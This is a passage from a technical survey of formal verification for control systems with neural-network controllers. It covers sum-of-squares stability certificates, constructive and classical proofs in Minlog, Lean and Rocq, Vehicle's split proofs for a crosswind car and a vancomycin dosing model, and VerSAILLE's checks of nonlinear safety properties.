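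D′ = (11/16)x² + (11/16)y² − (1/2)x²y + (5/8)x⁴.

Suppose the solver's answer for D′, rounded to two decimal places, is

(0.83x)² + (0.83y − 0.3x²)² + (0.73x²)².

Subtracting this sum from D′ leaves an error of

−0.0014x² − 0.0014y² − 0.002x²y + 0.0021x⁴.

The absorption step adds this error to the part set aside. The terms in x², y² and x⁴ only change the weights of squares that are already there. The mixed term becomes a square of its own:

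−0.002x²y = 0.001(y − x²)² − 0.001y² − 0.001x⁴.

The same trick works for any product of two monomials. Collecting all the terms gives an exact identity:

D = (0.83x)² + (0.83y − 0.3x²)² + (0.73x²)² + 0.001(y − x²)² + 0.0611x² + 0.0601y² + 0.0636x⁴.

Every coefficient is a fraction, and anyone can check the identity by hand. The coefficient of x⁴ on the right-hand side is 0.09 + 0.5329 + 0.001 + 0.0636 = 0.6875, which is 11/16.

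A program may need several attempts. If D′ is no longer a sum of squares, the part set aside was too large. If one of the final weights is negative, the solver's answer needs more digits. The attempts eventually succeed if D stays a sum of squares under every sufficiently small change to its coefficients. Some polynomials with rational coefficients lack this property, and a few of them are sums of squares only if the squares may have irrational coefficients.

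V needs no such correction because the program rounds its coefficients to fractions before calculating D from it. The rounded V may differ from the solver's V, as long as the identities hold.

### Positive definiteness with a witness

Constructively, V is positive definite if V(0) = 0 and V has a witness, which is a function η on the whole numbers such that, for every state s and every p,

|s| > 2^(−p) implies V(s) ≥ 2^(−η(p)).

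For V = x² + y² + x⁴, the function η(p) = 2p is a witness, because V is at least |s|² = x² + y². The last three weights in the identity for D are all above 0.06, so D ≥ 0.06|s|². Since 0.06 is more than 2^(−5), the function 2p + 5 is a witness for D.

Checking that V is positive at every nonzero rational number is not enough. The polynomial x²(x² − 2)² passes that test, but it is zero at √2. It has no witness, because it gets arbitrarily close to zero at rational numbers near √2. The function x²/(1 + x⁴) is positive at every nonzero real number, but it also has no witness, because it approaches zero as x grows.

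A witness η that works at fractions does extend to all real states, where it becomes η(p) + 2. In outline, the proof by Devadze, Magron and Streif starts from a real state s with |s| > 2^(−p):

1. A constructive proof that |s| > 2^(−p) includes a positive lower bound on the difference. A program can use it to find a state a with fractional coordinates, close enough to s that |a| > 2^(−p) as well.
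2. The modulus of continuity of V tells the program how close a must be to s for V(a) and V(s) to differ by at most 2^(−η(p)−1).
3. Since V(a) ≥ 2^(−η(p)), it follows that V(s) ≥ 2^(−η(p)−1).
4. Minlog confirms that a real number is positive by looking at one term of its sequence, which may lie slightly below the number. Giving up another factor of two allows for this, and the result is η(p) + 2.

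### From the identity to stability

A constructive proof of stability has to include a calculation of how close to the equilibrium a trajectory must start. Suppose we want every later state to stay within 2^(−p) of zero. Because V is continuous and V(0) = 0, its modulus of continuity gives a δ > 0 such that V(s) < 2^(−η(p)) whenever |s| ≤ δ. V never rises along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts within δ of zero keeps V below 2^(−η(p)). If a later state were further than 2^(−p) from zero, then by the witness η, V would be at least 2^(−η(p)) there, which is impossible. So every later state is within 2^(−p) of zero, and this last step is constructively valid because its conclusion is a non-strict inequality.

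In the example, V ≤ 2|s|² whenever |s| ≤ 1, so δ can be half of 2^(−p).

The proof of convergence uses the witness for D. As long as the state is further than δ from zero, each step lowers V by at least some fixed amount. V cannot go below zero, so a program can calculate the maximum number of steps for which this can continue. By then some state has come within δ of zero, and the stability argument covers all the states after it.

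This number of steps can be very large. Suppose the example starts from a state with V ≤ 1, and we want to know when all states will be within 2^(−10), or about a thousandth, of zero. Here δ is 2^(−11), and the witness 2p + 5 guarantees a decrease of only 2^(−27) per step.

| Method | Steps that are certainly enough |
|---|---|
| Count steps of size 2^(−27), as in the general proof | About 134 million |
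| Use D ≥ 0.06V, which also follows from the identity | 225 |
| Set aside 0.46 instead of 1/16 and round more finely | 23 |
| Solve the loop's equations by hand | 11 |

The general proof gives a bound that is useless to an engineer. The same identity also gives D ≥ 0.06V, so V shrinks by at least 6% per step, which improves the bound to 225. A better identity lowers it to 23. Neither improvement depends on constructive logic.

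### Which systems the published proofs cover

In their 2020 preprint, Devadze, Magron and Streif covered polynomial systems in both discrete and continuous time, but cited a textbook for the step from a Lyapunov function to stability. The 2025 journal version covers only discrete time.

Devadze and Streif (2023) have since taken up the missing step, the stability theorems themselves, in *Formal proofs for Lyapunov stability theorems in exact real arithmetic*. The conformlog library contains the discrete-time theorem. According to TU Chemnitz, the library also adds to Minlog the continuous functions with several inputs and outputs that a plant with more than one state requires. A proof of the continuous-time theorem would also have to show how to compute a solution of the differential equation.

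The solver and the correction step both run outside Minlog, but users need not trust either. The 2020 preprint has three examples, each with two or three variables, and the journal version has one, taken from the control literature. None of the examples contains a neural network. Devadze, Magron and Streif gave no running times in 2020, so there is little evidence of how the method performs on larger systems.

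### What a ReLU controller would need

A ReLU is not a polynomial, but a few polynomial conditions describe it exactly. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, use three of them for a neuron with input z and output y:

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0, y(y − z) = 0.

A ReLU neuron with input z has output y = max(0, z), which is equivalent to the three conditions y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The model of the closed loop has one variable and three such conditions for each hidden neuron, linear equations for the output layer, and polynomial equations for the plant. It contains the network twice, once at the current state and once at the next. The Lyapunov function V can then depend on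 the hidden neurons' outputs as well as on the state, so it can have kinks in the same places as the network.

A proof of decrease can now write D as a sum of squares plus other terms. Each of these terms is either any polynomial multiple of an expression that the model sets to zero or a sum of squares multiplied by an expression that the model makes nonnegative.

The controller with two neurons from earlier sections shows how this works. With r = max(x, 0) and s = max(−x, 0), the next state is r/2 − 3s/10, and the model's equation r(r − x) = 0 becomes rs = 0 because x = r − s. For V(x) = x²,

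V(x) − V(g(x)) = (3/4)r² + (91/100)s² − (17/10)rs.

This identity holds for all numbers r and s, and its last term is zero for the actual network. The other two terms are squares with positive weights, so V never increases. Since x² = r² + s² when rs = 0, the identity shows that V falls by at least (3/4)x². No step of the proof depends on the sign of x, so the proof also holds for constructive reals.

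For a trained network, a solver has to find the identity. Detailleur and colleagues describe the ReLUs exactly, and the theorem that derives stability from V is standard. They search for V, the squares, the multipliers and the estimated region of attraction by solving a sequence of semidefinite programs. Standard solvers for these programs use floating point and accept equations that hold only up to a tolerance, so their output is a candidate that still has to be proved.

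Much of the correction method still applies. The multiplier of an equation can be any polynomial, so a program can round it freely, compute the remainder of D, and apply perturbation and absorption to it. The multiplier of an inequality must still be a sum of squares after rounding, which is possible if the solver's solution satisfies this condition with some margin.

Detailleur and colleagues assume that zero is an equilibrium, which must hold exactly for the stored network. If the two-neuron controller's output is too large by 10^(−8), positive states follow x(k+1) = x(k)/2 + 10^(−8), and the equilibrium moves to 2 × 10^(−8). V(x) = x² then rises at zero, so no identity can prove that it falls. A numerical check that leaves out a neighbourhood of zero would not detect this. The proof has to use the true equilibrium, for example by replacing V with (x − 2 × 10^(−8))².

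A related problem occurs when a hidden neuron is active at the equilibrium, with an output of, say, 1. D is zero at the equilibrium, so every square in the identity must be zero there. The solver usually produces squares that are tiny but positive there, and absorption cannot remove this error because D has no margin at that point. The problem can be avoided by measuring each neuron's output relative to its equilibrium value and leaving the constant 1 out of the list of monomials.

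The number of variables also grows quickly. A network with 192 ReLUs, like the vancomycin controller, needs 384 variables for its two copies. If the squares contain only linear terms, the matrix Q has 384 rows and about 74,000 distinct entries, which a solver can probably handle. Adding all products of two variables gives more than 74,000 rows and almost three billion entries. Detailleur and colleagues cite earlier work in which the method scaled to large networks. However, deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even for a loop with a single neuron, so no method is likely to be fast on every loop.

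The plant must also be polynomial, so a pendulum or quadrotor model with sines and cosines first needs a change of variables or a polynomial approximation with a proved error bound. The same applies to activation functions such as tanh, which satisfies no polynomial equation. For y = tanh(x), Detailleur and colleagues give the conditions −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and y(x − y) ≥ 0. These allow many outputs that tanh never produces, and V has to fall for all of them. As an alternative, they propose new activation functions that resemble tanh and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but have exact polynomial descriptions. They also extend the exact description to recurrent networks, which keep an internal memory.

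### Sums of squares in Lean and Rocq

Checking an exact sum of squares does not require constructive reals. Reservoir, the package index for Lean, describes a tactic called *sos* that also starts from a numerical solver, CSDP. The tactic rounds the solver's numbers to fractions, trying the denominators 1 to 31 and then powers of two up to 2^66. It then factors the resulting matrix as LDLᵀ, where D is diagonal and L is triangular with ones on its diagonal. This factorisation needs no square roots, so the tactic can compute it exactly. Lean's kernel checks that the weights of the squares are nonnegative.

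For the decrease in the polynomial example, such a factorisation gives

(3/4)x² + (3/4)(y − x²/3)² + (29/48)x⁴.

This sum has three squares, whereas perturbation and absorption produced seven, and it reserves no margin to absorb rounding error. The tactic supports only rational certificates, so it cannot prove inequalities whose sum-of-squares decompositions all have irrational coefficients.

ValidSDP, a Rocq library by Érik Martin-Dorel and Pierre Roux, leaves the solver's matrix Q in floating point. It bounds the difference between each coefficient of the polynomial and the corresponding coefficient that Q produces. If no difference exceeds e and the list of monomials has n entries, a correction to Q with entries of at most e in absolute value makes the identity exact. Such a correction can lower vᵀQv by at most n·e for a vector v of length 1, so ValidSDP only needs to show that Q stays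 positive semidefinite when n·e is subtracted from each diagonal entry.

To show this, ValidSDP runs a Cholesky decomposition, a standard test for positive definite matrices, in floating point. A theorem proved in Rocq bounds the rounding error, and the library subtracts a little more from the diagonal to cover that error. If the decomposition still succeeds, the polynomial is nonnegative. The final theorem is about Rocq's classical reals. The method avoids large fractions, which should help when Q has hundreds of rows, but it needs a margin, as perturbation does.

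Both tools prove that a polynomial is nonnegative. To prove stability, a user has to combine the result with a theorem about trajectories.

### Stability theorems over the classical reals

Doll and Shames supply such a theorem in Lean. They require, instead of a witness, that at least one sublevel set {s : V(s) ≤ c} with c > 0 be compact, which for a plant with finitely many real state variables means closed and bounded. This condition excludes x²/(1 + x⁴), because all its sublevel sets contain states arbitrarily far from zero. In their version, V is zero exactly on a set K, which can be a single equilibrium or, for example, a closed path that a robot should follow.

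The proof shows by contradiction that small sublevel sets of V lie close to K. Suppose there is a neighbourhood of K such that every sublevel set has a point outside it. Choose such points with V at most 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. By compactness, a subsequence converges, and V is zero at its limit, so the limit lies in K. The subsequence must then eventually enter the neighbourhood, which contradicts the choice of points outside it.

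This argument does not provide a δ for a given ε, because it gives no way to find the convergent points or to tell how small the sublevel set must be. The constructive proof uses the witness instead of compactness, so the user has to supply one. This is easy for a polynomial with an exact identity, since the weights of the squares provide the witness. For a V that is itself a neural network, someone would have to prove a lower bound on V at every distance from the equilibrium.

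Control engineers often ask for similar information anyway. Detailleur and colleagues use a definition that requires an increasing function α, zero only at zero, with V(x) ≥ α(|x|). A program that can calculate positive lower bounds on α(2^(−p)) can turn α into a witness, but the textbook version of the definition requires only that α exists.

Doll and Shames also prove the small-gain theorem, which does give an explicit bound. A component has gain γ and bias β if the size of its output is at most γ times the size of its input, plus β. If two components with gains γ₁ and γ₂ form a feedback loop and γ₁γ₂ < 1, the loop as a whole has a finite gain as well. With external inputs e₁ and e₂, the proof bounds the signal u₁ entering the first component:

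(1 − γ₁γ₂)·‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖e₁‖ + γ₂(‖e₂‖ + β₁) + β₂.

A program can calculate the result of dividing by 1 − γ₁γ₂, even though the proof is in a classical library. Doll and Shames do not need to assume that the loop's equations have a unique solution, because the bound holds for every solution. A ReLU controller has a finite gain, which makes the theorem attractive for learned controllers. But a plant that is unstable without control has no finite gain, so the theorem cannot apply directly to the systems that most need a controller.

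In *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026) prove the theorem on unique solutions to differential equations, which Rouhling's pendulum proof lacked. They use it to study how a humanoid robot estimates which way is up. The robot combines readings of acceleration, rotation and velocity, and a differential equation describes how the error in its estimate changes.

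Affeldt and colleagues prove in Rocq that every solution starting from a physically possible error converges to one of two equilibria, one where the error is zero and one where the estimated vertical points in the opposite direction. The original paper proof also shows that almost all solutions reach the correct equilibrium, but the Rocq theorem does not include this result. The Rocq proof uses Cohen and Rouhling's version of LaSalle's principle and proves all of its hypotheses. It concerns a hand-designed estimator, not a neural controller.

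Although their library is classical, Affeldt and colleagues chose to write some bounds out explicitly. Their basic existence theorem gives a formula for how long a solution is certain to exist:

min{b − a, r/(kr + h), ρ/k}.

Here the equation is defined from time a to time b, and r limits how far the solution may move from its starting value. The constant k bounds how strongly the rate of change depends on the state, h is the largest rate of change at the starting value, and ρ is any positive number below 1. For x′ = −2x with x(0) = 1 from time 0 to time 1, choosing r = 1 and ρ = 1/2 gives k = h = 2 and a guaranteed time of 1/4. Affeldt and colleagues kept the formula visible because later proofs needed it.

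### What constructive arithmetic adds

A classical proof can include bounds that a program can calculate, but a constructive proof of stability always does, because it has to show how to calculate δ from ε. Program extraction can then turn the constructive proof into a program that calculates δ. Devadze, Flessing and Streif (2021) consider program extraction especially interesting for controller design, since a controller is a program that has to guarantee properties such as stability.

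The program extracted from the stability theorem takes a witness, a modulus of continuity and a tolerance, and calculates how close to the equilibrium the system has to start. It is not a controller, but an engineer could use its answer to set a limit on the initial error. With a convergence proof, the program could also calculate how long to wait before treating a failure to settle as a fault. The answer is only as good as the estimate inside the proof, as the 134 million steps in the example show, so a user who wants a practical limit has to prove a sharper estimate.

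Such a limit can be just as reliable in Lean. A user can state the theorem as V(g(x)) ≤ 0.94·V(x), prove it from the same sum of squares, and calculate the 225 steps from that inequality. But Lean does not warn a user whose theorem says only that some δ exists, whereas Minlog accepts a constructive proof of that statement only if the proof shows how to find δ.

The main drawback of the constructive approach is the difficulty of sharing results with larger libraries. Rocq already had a constructive theory of differential equations when Affeldt and colleagues began, but it was not directly compatible with the classical libraries they needed for geometry and for LaSalle's principle, so they developed a new theory. A sum-of-squares identity is easier to reuse because it contains only fractions, and Minlog, Lean and Rocq can all check the same one.

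## Proving safety for unlimited time

Unlike a reachability tool, an invariant can cover unlimited time, but it has to hold for the plant and the network together. Proof assistants are good at reasoning about plants and numerical verifiers at bounding networks, so Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof between them:

- A verifier proves that the network N has some property P.
- A proof assistant proves that the closed loop is safe with any function that has property P.

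Applying the second result to N shows that the actual loop is safe. The proof assistant never needs the network's weights, which matters because there are so many of them. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

The user has to find a property P that is strong enough for the proof about the plant to succeed but weak enough for a useful network to satisfy. A good way to find P is to work out how one action affects the next state.

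### The car in a crosswind

The road is 6 units wide, so the car is on it while its distance from the centre line is less than 3. The state consists of the wind speed w, the car's position x across the road, its sideways velocity v, and the latest sensor reading s. At each step the wind changes by d and the sensor makes an error e, with |d| ≤ 1 and |e| ≤ 0.25 as before. The rules are:

- w(k+1) = w(k) + d(k+1)
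- x(k+1) = x(k) + v(k) + w(k+1)
- s(k+1) = x(k+1) + e(k+1)
- v(k+1) = v(k) + N(s(k+1), s(k))

An action changes the velocity, so it first affects the position one step later. That position is

x(k+2) = x(k+1) + v(k+1) + w(k+2) = x(k+1) + v(k) + w(k+1) + N(s(k+1), s(k)) + d(k+2).

By the rule for positions, v(k) + w(k+1) equals x(k+1) − x(k). Velocity and wind speed therefore drop out:

x(k+2) = 2x(k+1) − x(k) + N(s(k+1), s(k)) + d(k+2).

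The network receives readings, not positions, so the next step replaces each position with its reading minus the error:

x(k+2) = [N(s(k+1), s(k)) + 2s(k+1) − s(k)] − 2e(k+1) + e(k) + d(k+2).

Only the part in square brackets depends on the network. The verifier has to show that its size is below 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The two error terms add at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1, so

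|x(k+2)| < 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3.

The car is still on the road, and its next reading is below 3.25 in size, so the same argument applies to the following step and, by induction, to all later steps. To start the induction, suppose the car is at rest on the centre line in still air, with a reading of 0. Its first position is then at most 1 from the centre, and its first reading is at most 1.25 in size.

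The argument fails for any bound above 1.25. If the verifier could only prove a bound of 1.3, the argument would allow a position of 3.05, which is off the road. A controller that outputs s(k) − 2s(k+1) makes the bracket exactly zero, because it cancels the movement predicted from the last two readings. The network may differ from this rule by up to 1.25.

The argument can also be written as an invariant of a single state:

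|x| < 3, |s − x| ≤ 0.25 and |x + v + w| < 2.

This set of states is unbounded. The wind speed can grow by 1 at every step, and the car stays on the road as long as its velocity grows in the opposite direction. A tool that tracks separate bounds on the wind speed and the velocity would have to let those bounds grow forever. In the split proof, the verifier only has to examine a square of sensor readings 6.5 units wide. But the model assumes the car can reach any sideways velocity, which a real car cannot.

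The proof works for constructive reals as well as for Agda's rational numbers. The strict bound on the network includes a witness, which is a positive gap between the bounded quantity and 1.25. The same gap shows that |x| is strictly below 3.

### From metres to network inputs

The network does not receive readings in metres. Daggitt and colleagues rescale each reading from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1 by computing (s + 4)/8. With a and b for the rescaled current and previous readings, the verifier has to prove that the network's output y satisfies

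|y + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25 for all a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

This is the same property, but much harder to recognise. Someone who wrote both versions by hand, one for the verifier and one for the proof assistant, could easily make them differ. Vehicle generates both from one specification, which the user writes in metres. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two versions the "embedding gap".

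The generated files of the 2026 paper show why this step needs care. The Agda and Imandra files rescale with (s + 4)/8, but the printed Rocq listing has s + 4/8, which may be only a typo. If the actual Rocq file also omitted the parentheses, Rocq would still accept the safety proof, but the axiom about the network would mostly concern inputs that Marabou had never checked.

Vehicle also has to translate logic. Its users write every condition as a Boolean, a true-or-false value. Agda and Rocq distinguish conditions that a program must be able to test, such as a comparison inside an if-statement, from statements that need a proof, such as a claim about all possible inputs. Vehicle's type checker works out which kind each expression has to be.

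The four proof assistants receive the result in different forms:

| Proof assistant | The network | Its property | Link to Vehicle's stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | A function without a definition | A statement accepted on the basis of the stored result | Yes |
| Rocq | A function without a definition | An axiom | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | A parameter of a locale | An assumption of the locale | No |
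| Imandra | A function with a hidden definition | An axiom | No |

Where there is such a link, Vehicle stores a hash of the network file (a short code that changes if the file changes) so that it can detect whether someone has retrained the network since the verification. A locale in Isabelle/HOL is a named set of parameters and assumptions. Theorems proved inside it apply only to functions that meet the assumptions, so Daggitt and colleagues do not have to add an axiom to the whole theory. If someone later proves the property for a concrete network in Isabelle/HOL, all theorems in the locale become theorems about that network.

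### A model of drug concentration

The vancomycin controller is harder to verify because the drug concentration changes continuously between doses. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, describe the medical side of the case study. Too high a concentration can damage the kidneys, and too low a concentration may fail to cure the infection. Their model treats the body as a single volume that absorbs an oral dose and then eliminates it. A dose D produces the concentration

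C(D, t) = D·ka/(V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

at time t after the patient takes it. Here ka is the rate of absorption, ke the rate of elimination, and V the volume. The Rocq file that Vehicle generated has ka = 9/2, ke = 7/2 and V = 10, without units. With these constants the formula becomes

C(D, t) = 0.45·D·(e^(−3.5t) − e^(−4.5t)).

The concentration must never exceed 30. Because the proof starts from a formula for the concentration, it does not need to show in Rocq that the underlying differential equation has a unique solution, a step that caused difficulties in other continuous-time proofs.

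The concentration from one dose rises to a peak and then falls. At the peak its rate of change is zero, so 3.5·e^(−3.5t) = 4.5·e^(−4.5t). This gives e^t = 9/7, so the peak is at t = ln(9/7), or about 0.2513.

If the current concentration is c and the network chooses the dose y, the new dose adds at most its peak. The network property is therefore

c + C(y, ln(9/7)) ≤ 30 for every c from 0 to 30.

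For fixed constants, the peak is a fixed multiple of y, so the property is linear in the network's input and output. Marabou can check it once someone replaces the irrational multiplier with a fraction.

### Fractions in place of exponentials

Vehicle receives a lower and an upper bound for each exponential at the peak:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Actual value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−3.5·ln(9/7)) | 0.4149 | 0.414949… | 0.4150 |
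| e^(−4.5·ln(9/7)) | 0.3227 | 0.322738… | 0.3228 |
| Peak concentration per unit of dose | 0.041445 | 0.041495… | 0.041535 |

The last row follows from the other two. Absorption is faster than elimination here, so ka − ke is positive. The first exponential, e^(−ke·t), decays more slowly than the second, so the difference in the brackets is also positive. Combining the upper bound on the first exponential with the lower bound on the second therefore gives an upper bound on the peak: 0.45·(0.4150 − 0.3227) = 0.041535.

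If elimination were faster than absorption, ka − ke and the difference of exponentials would both be negative. The factor in front would then be negative, so an upper bound on the peak would require a lower bound on the difference, computed from the lower bound on e^(−ke·t) and the upper bound on e^(−ka·t).

The prose of *Vancomycert* swaps these two cases, but its Vehicle specification has them right. If the specification had used 0.041445 in place of 0.041535, a patient with no drug in the blood could have received a dose of 723.8, above the exact limit of 723.0, with an actual peak of about 30.04. With the correct bound, the largest permitted dose is about 722.3, less than 0.1% below the exact limit.

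Vehicle does not check the four bounds on the exponentials. Daggitt and colleagues prove them in Rocq with CoqInterval's tactic, which encloses one part of an expression at a time. For the first exponential, the calculation could run as follows:

1. ln(9/7) lies between 0.25131 and 0.25132.
2. Multiplying by −3.5 gives an interval from −0.87962 to −0.879585.
3. The exponential of any number in that interval lies between 0.41494 and 0.41496.
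4. This is inside the required range of 0.4149 to 0.4150.

If step 1 used only four decimal places, the lower end in step 3 would drop to about 0.4148, and the proof would fail even though the claim is true. CoqInterval works with the real numbers of Rocq's standard library, so the proof must also translate between these and the reals of MathComp Analysis.

These bounds could be proved without exponentials. The first exponential is (7/9)^3.5, and its square is the fraction (7/9)^7, about 0.172182. Since 0.4149² is about 0.172142 and 0.4150² is 0.172225, comparing fractions is enough to show that the exponential lies between 0.4149 and 0.4150. The same method works for the second exponential, whose square is (7/9)^9. Whenever both rates are fractions, the two exponentials at the peak are fractions raised to fractional powers, so they are algebraic numbers. At most other times the exponentials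 are not algebraic, so a proof about the whole curve still needs the exponential function.

### Induction over doses

The controller gives a dose every 2 time units. The model computes the total concentration as the sum of C(D, t) over all doses given so far. The Rocq proof shows by induction on the number of doses that this total stays between 0 and 30 at all times.

Suppose the total concentration from the first n doses never exceeds 30, and the controller now gives another dose, y. Until then, the total is at most 30 by assumption. Afterwards, the older doses are all past their peaks, because each was given at least 2 time units earlier and a dose peaks after ln(9/7) ≈ 0.2513, so their combined concentration only falls from its value c at the time of the new dose. The new dose adds at most its peak, so the total is at most c + C(y, ln(9/7)), which is at most 30 by the network property.

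The dosing interval matters only for the claim about older doses. A network that passes Marabou's check is therefore safe in this model for any fixed interval of at least ln(9/7). Vehicle cannot compare the interval with an irrational number, so this condition must also be proved in Rocq.

The idea of the proof is short, but the proof takes about 1,200 lines, and much of the work concerns derivatives. The function max(0, C) has a kink at the moment of each dose, so Daggitt and colleagues had to prove that it has the same derivative as C wherever C is positive. They have since added a general version of this result to MathComp Analysis. Their proof is classical, but the case split on whether t is before or after the new dose would also be allowed for constructive reals, because the conclusion is a non-strict inequality.

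The theorem proved in Rocq covers any positive rates with ka ≠ ke. Only the Marabou check depends on the patient's constants, and only through the peak concentration per unit of dose. A network that passes at 0.041535 also passes for every patient with a smaller value, provided the dosing interval is at least as long as that patient's peak time. One check could therefore cover a whole group of patients.

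### What happens at the limit

The specification has an awkward consequence at the edge of its range, when the concentration is exactly 30. The safety condition then requires a dose of at most 0, and another condition requires every dose to be at least 0, so the network must output exactly 0 for every permitted temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

A network whose last layer is a ReLU can do this, but Marabou cannot express the strict inequalities needed to check it. To prove that a value is at most 30, a verifier has to look for a value strictly above 30. Sirman and colleagues therefore made the conditions strict. At a concentration of 30, the dose would then have to be both below 0 and above 0, which is impossible.

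Their solution is to split the range of concentrations:

- From 0 to 29.7, the current concentration plus the new dose's peak must be below 30.
- From 29.7 to 30, the dose must be below 0.001.
- Over the whole range, the dose must be above 0.

They also add a small positive number to the output when they export the network, so that the last condition holds. Any dose below 0.001 then counts as 0.

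The proof needs this rounding rule because without it the network gives a tiny positive dose at a concentration of 30, which breaks the original safety condition. With the rule, every dose at a concentration above 29.7 becomes 0, and doses at lower concentrations either stay the same or become 0, so the original conditions hold everywhere. Sirman and colleagues state that their Rocq files contain a proof of this step. The closed-loop theorem must therefore cover the network together with the rounding rule, and the device's control software must include the same rule. The practical difference is small, because a dose of 0.001 raises the concentration by only about 0.00004.

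The rule introduces a jump at 0.001, which makes it uncomputable on the constructive reals. Subtracting 0.001 from the network's output and replacing negative results with 0 also meets the original conditions and needs only one more ReLU.

### What the vancomycin theorem leaves out

The patient may already have some of the drug in the blood when treatment starts. In the model, this initial concentration affects only the choice of the first dose and is not included in the total that the theorem bounds. Suppose the initial concentration is 29. The network can give a first dose of at most about 24, which on its own produces a peak concentration of about 1. The modelled total therefore stays at or below 1 until the second dose, even though the actual concentration starts at 29.

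This gap is easy to close. If no earlier dose is still being absorbed, an initial concentration c falls as c·e^(−3.5t). Adding this term to the total gives a stronger theorem, which the existing network property is strong enough to prove. During the first interval, the initial drug contributes at most c, and c plus the first dose's peak is at most 30. Afterwards the term keeps falling, like the contributions of the older doses. The controller's input would also have to include this term.

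In this model, elimination is proportional to concentration, so the sum over doses gives the exact total and provides no extra safety margin. Both papers instead describe the sum as an overestimate, on the grounds that the body eliminates more of the drug at higher concentrations.

For the other inputs, Marabou's result covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white blood cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. The Rocq theorem fixes all four at their initial values and treats the network as a function of the concentration alone. In reality, temperature and white blood cell count change during treatment. The induction still works as long as they stay within these ranges, because the network property holds for all values there. The proof doesn't show that they do, so the guarantee would not cover a patient with a fever of 40.5 °C.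 The device could avoid this by replacing any value outside its range with the nearest permitted one before running the network.

Unlike the crosswind model, this one does not include measurement error. If a sensor reads the concentration too low by m, a single dose could raise the true concentration to 30 + m.

The conditions also do not require the network to cure the patient. A network that always outputs 0.0005 satisfies all of them, but under the rounding rule it never gives any drug. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them, because their aim was to demonstrate the verification method.

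### The network property as an axiom

The generated Rocq file contains nine axioms. Six are simple facts about the constants, such as 0 < 9/2, which Rocq could prove by calculation. The other three are the conditions on the network, which Rocq cannot check because the file does not define the network.

Apart from the risk of a wrong answer from Marabou, axioms of this kind could contradict each other. This would happen if no function satisfied them all, and Rocq could then prove any statement from them. Strict versions of the safety and dose conditions over the whole range would have contradicted each other. A correct verifier protects against this problem because it would find a counterexample for every network. The published conditions are consistent, since a constant dose of 0.0005 satisfies them all.

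A mistake in the constants would be harder to notice. The verification command printed by Daggitt and colleagues swaps the two rates, giving 3.5 for absorption and 4.5 for elimination. A network verified with those values could give a dose of about 930, which would raise the concentration to almost 39 under the intended constants. The generated file has the intended values, and Vehicle takes them from the stored verification result, so the mistake is probably only in the printed command.

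### Nonlinear properties in VerSAILLE

The crosswind and vancomycin proofs both depend on a linear network property, and many systems do not have one. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that allows polynomial properties. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that can contain differential equations. Its formulas can state, for example, that a condition holds after every possible run of a program. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic.

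VerSAILLE starts from a control envelope, which is a description of all the actions a controller may take in each state. The method has three steps:

1. An engineer proves in KeYmaera X that every controller within the envelope keeps the system safe, using an invariant.
2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted actions.
3. A verifier looks for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action violates the formula.

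If the verifier finds no such state, the control loop with the network is safe for unlimited time. Users of Vehicle have to find the network property themselves, whereas VerSAILLE derives it from the envelope and the invariant.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a small example in which a car must stay at a positive position p. Its controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v with p + Tv > 0, and the invariant is p > 0, so the network must choose a v that satisfies p + Tv > 0 whenever p > 0. This is enough because the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + Tv, and both positions are positive.

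Adaptive cruise control needs a nonlinear property. Let p be the distance to the car ahead and v the rate at which it changes, so v is negative when the cars are getting closer. A car that can brake at rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid a collision, which gives the invariant

p > 0 and 2B·p ≥ v².

Teuber and colleagues set B = 100 and allow up to 0.1 seconds between decisions. Suppose p = 5 and v = −25. The car needs a distance of 625/200 = 3.125 to stop, so it still has enough room. If it coasts for 0.1 seconds, the distance shrinks to 2.5, which is not enough. If it brakes fully instead, the distance shrinks to 3 and the closing speed falls to 15, which requires only 1.125. The envelope permits full braking in this state but not coasting.

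Teuber and colleagues built a verifier called N³V to check such properties. It replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations and passes the resulting problems to nnenum, a verifier for linear properties. Some counterexamples that nnenum finds exist only because of the approximation. A ReLU network is a single linear function in each region around a counterexample, so the solver Z3 can check the original polynomial condition there without encoding the whole network.

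N³V took 87 seconds to analyse a cruise control network with four layers of 64 ReLUs. It discarded 1,889 false counterexample regions but also found real ones. About 3% of the inputs led to unsafe actions, including some near p = 5 and v = −25 that ended in a crash. After two more rounds of training that often started from the unsafe states, the network was safe except at distances below 0.08 with v between −2 and 0.1. Emergency braking could cover that region.

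Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability tools on 0.009% of the same states. Only NNV proved safety, and only for 0.1 seconds, after running for 711 seconds. N³V checked the full range of states for the retrained network in 124 seconds, and its result holds for a trip of any length.

### Aircraft and airships

The largest networks in the study give pilots advice on how to avoid a collision. There is a separate network for each previous piece of advice, and each has 270 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues considered only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, and they left out the message that there is no conflict. Two of the eight networks they tested were safe:

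| Previous advice | Result | Running time | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None |
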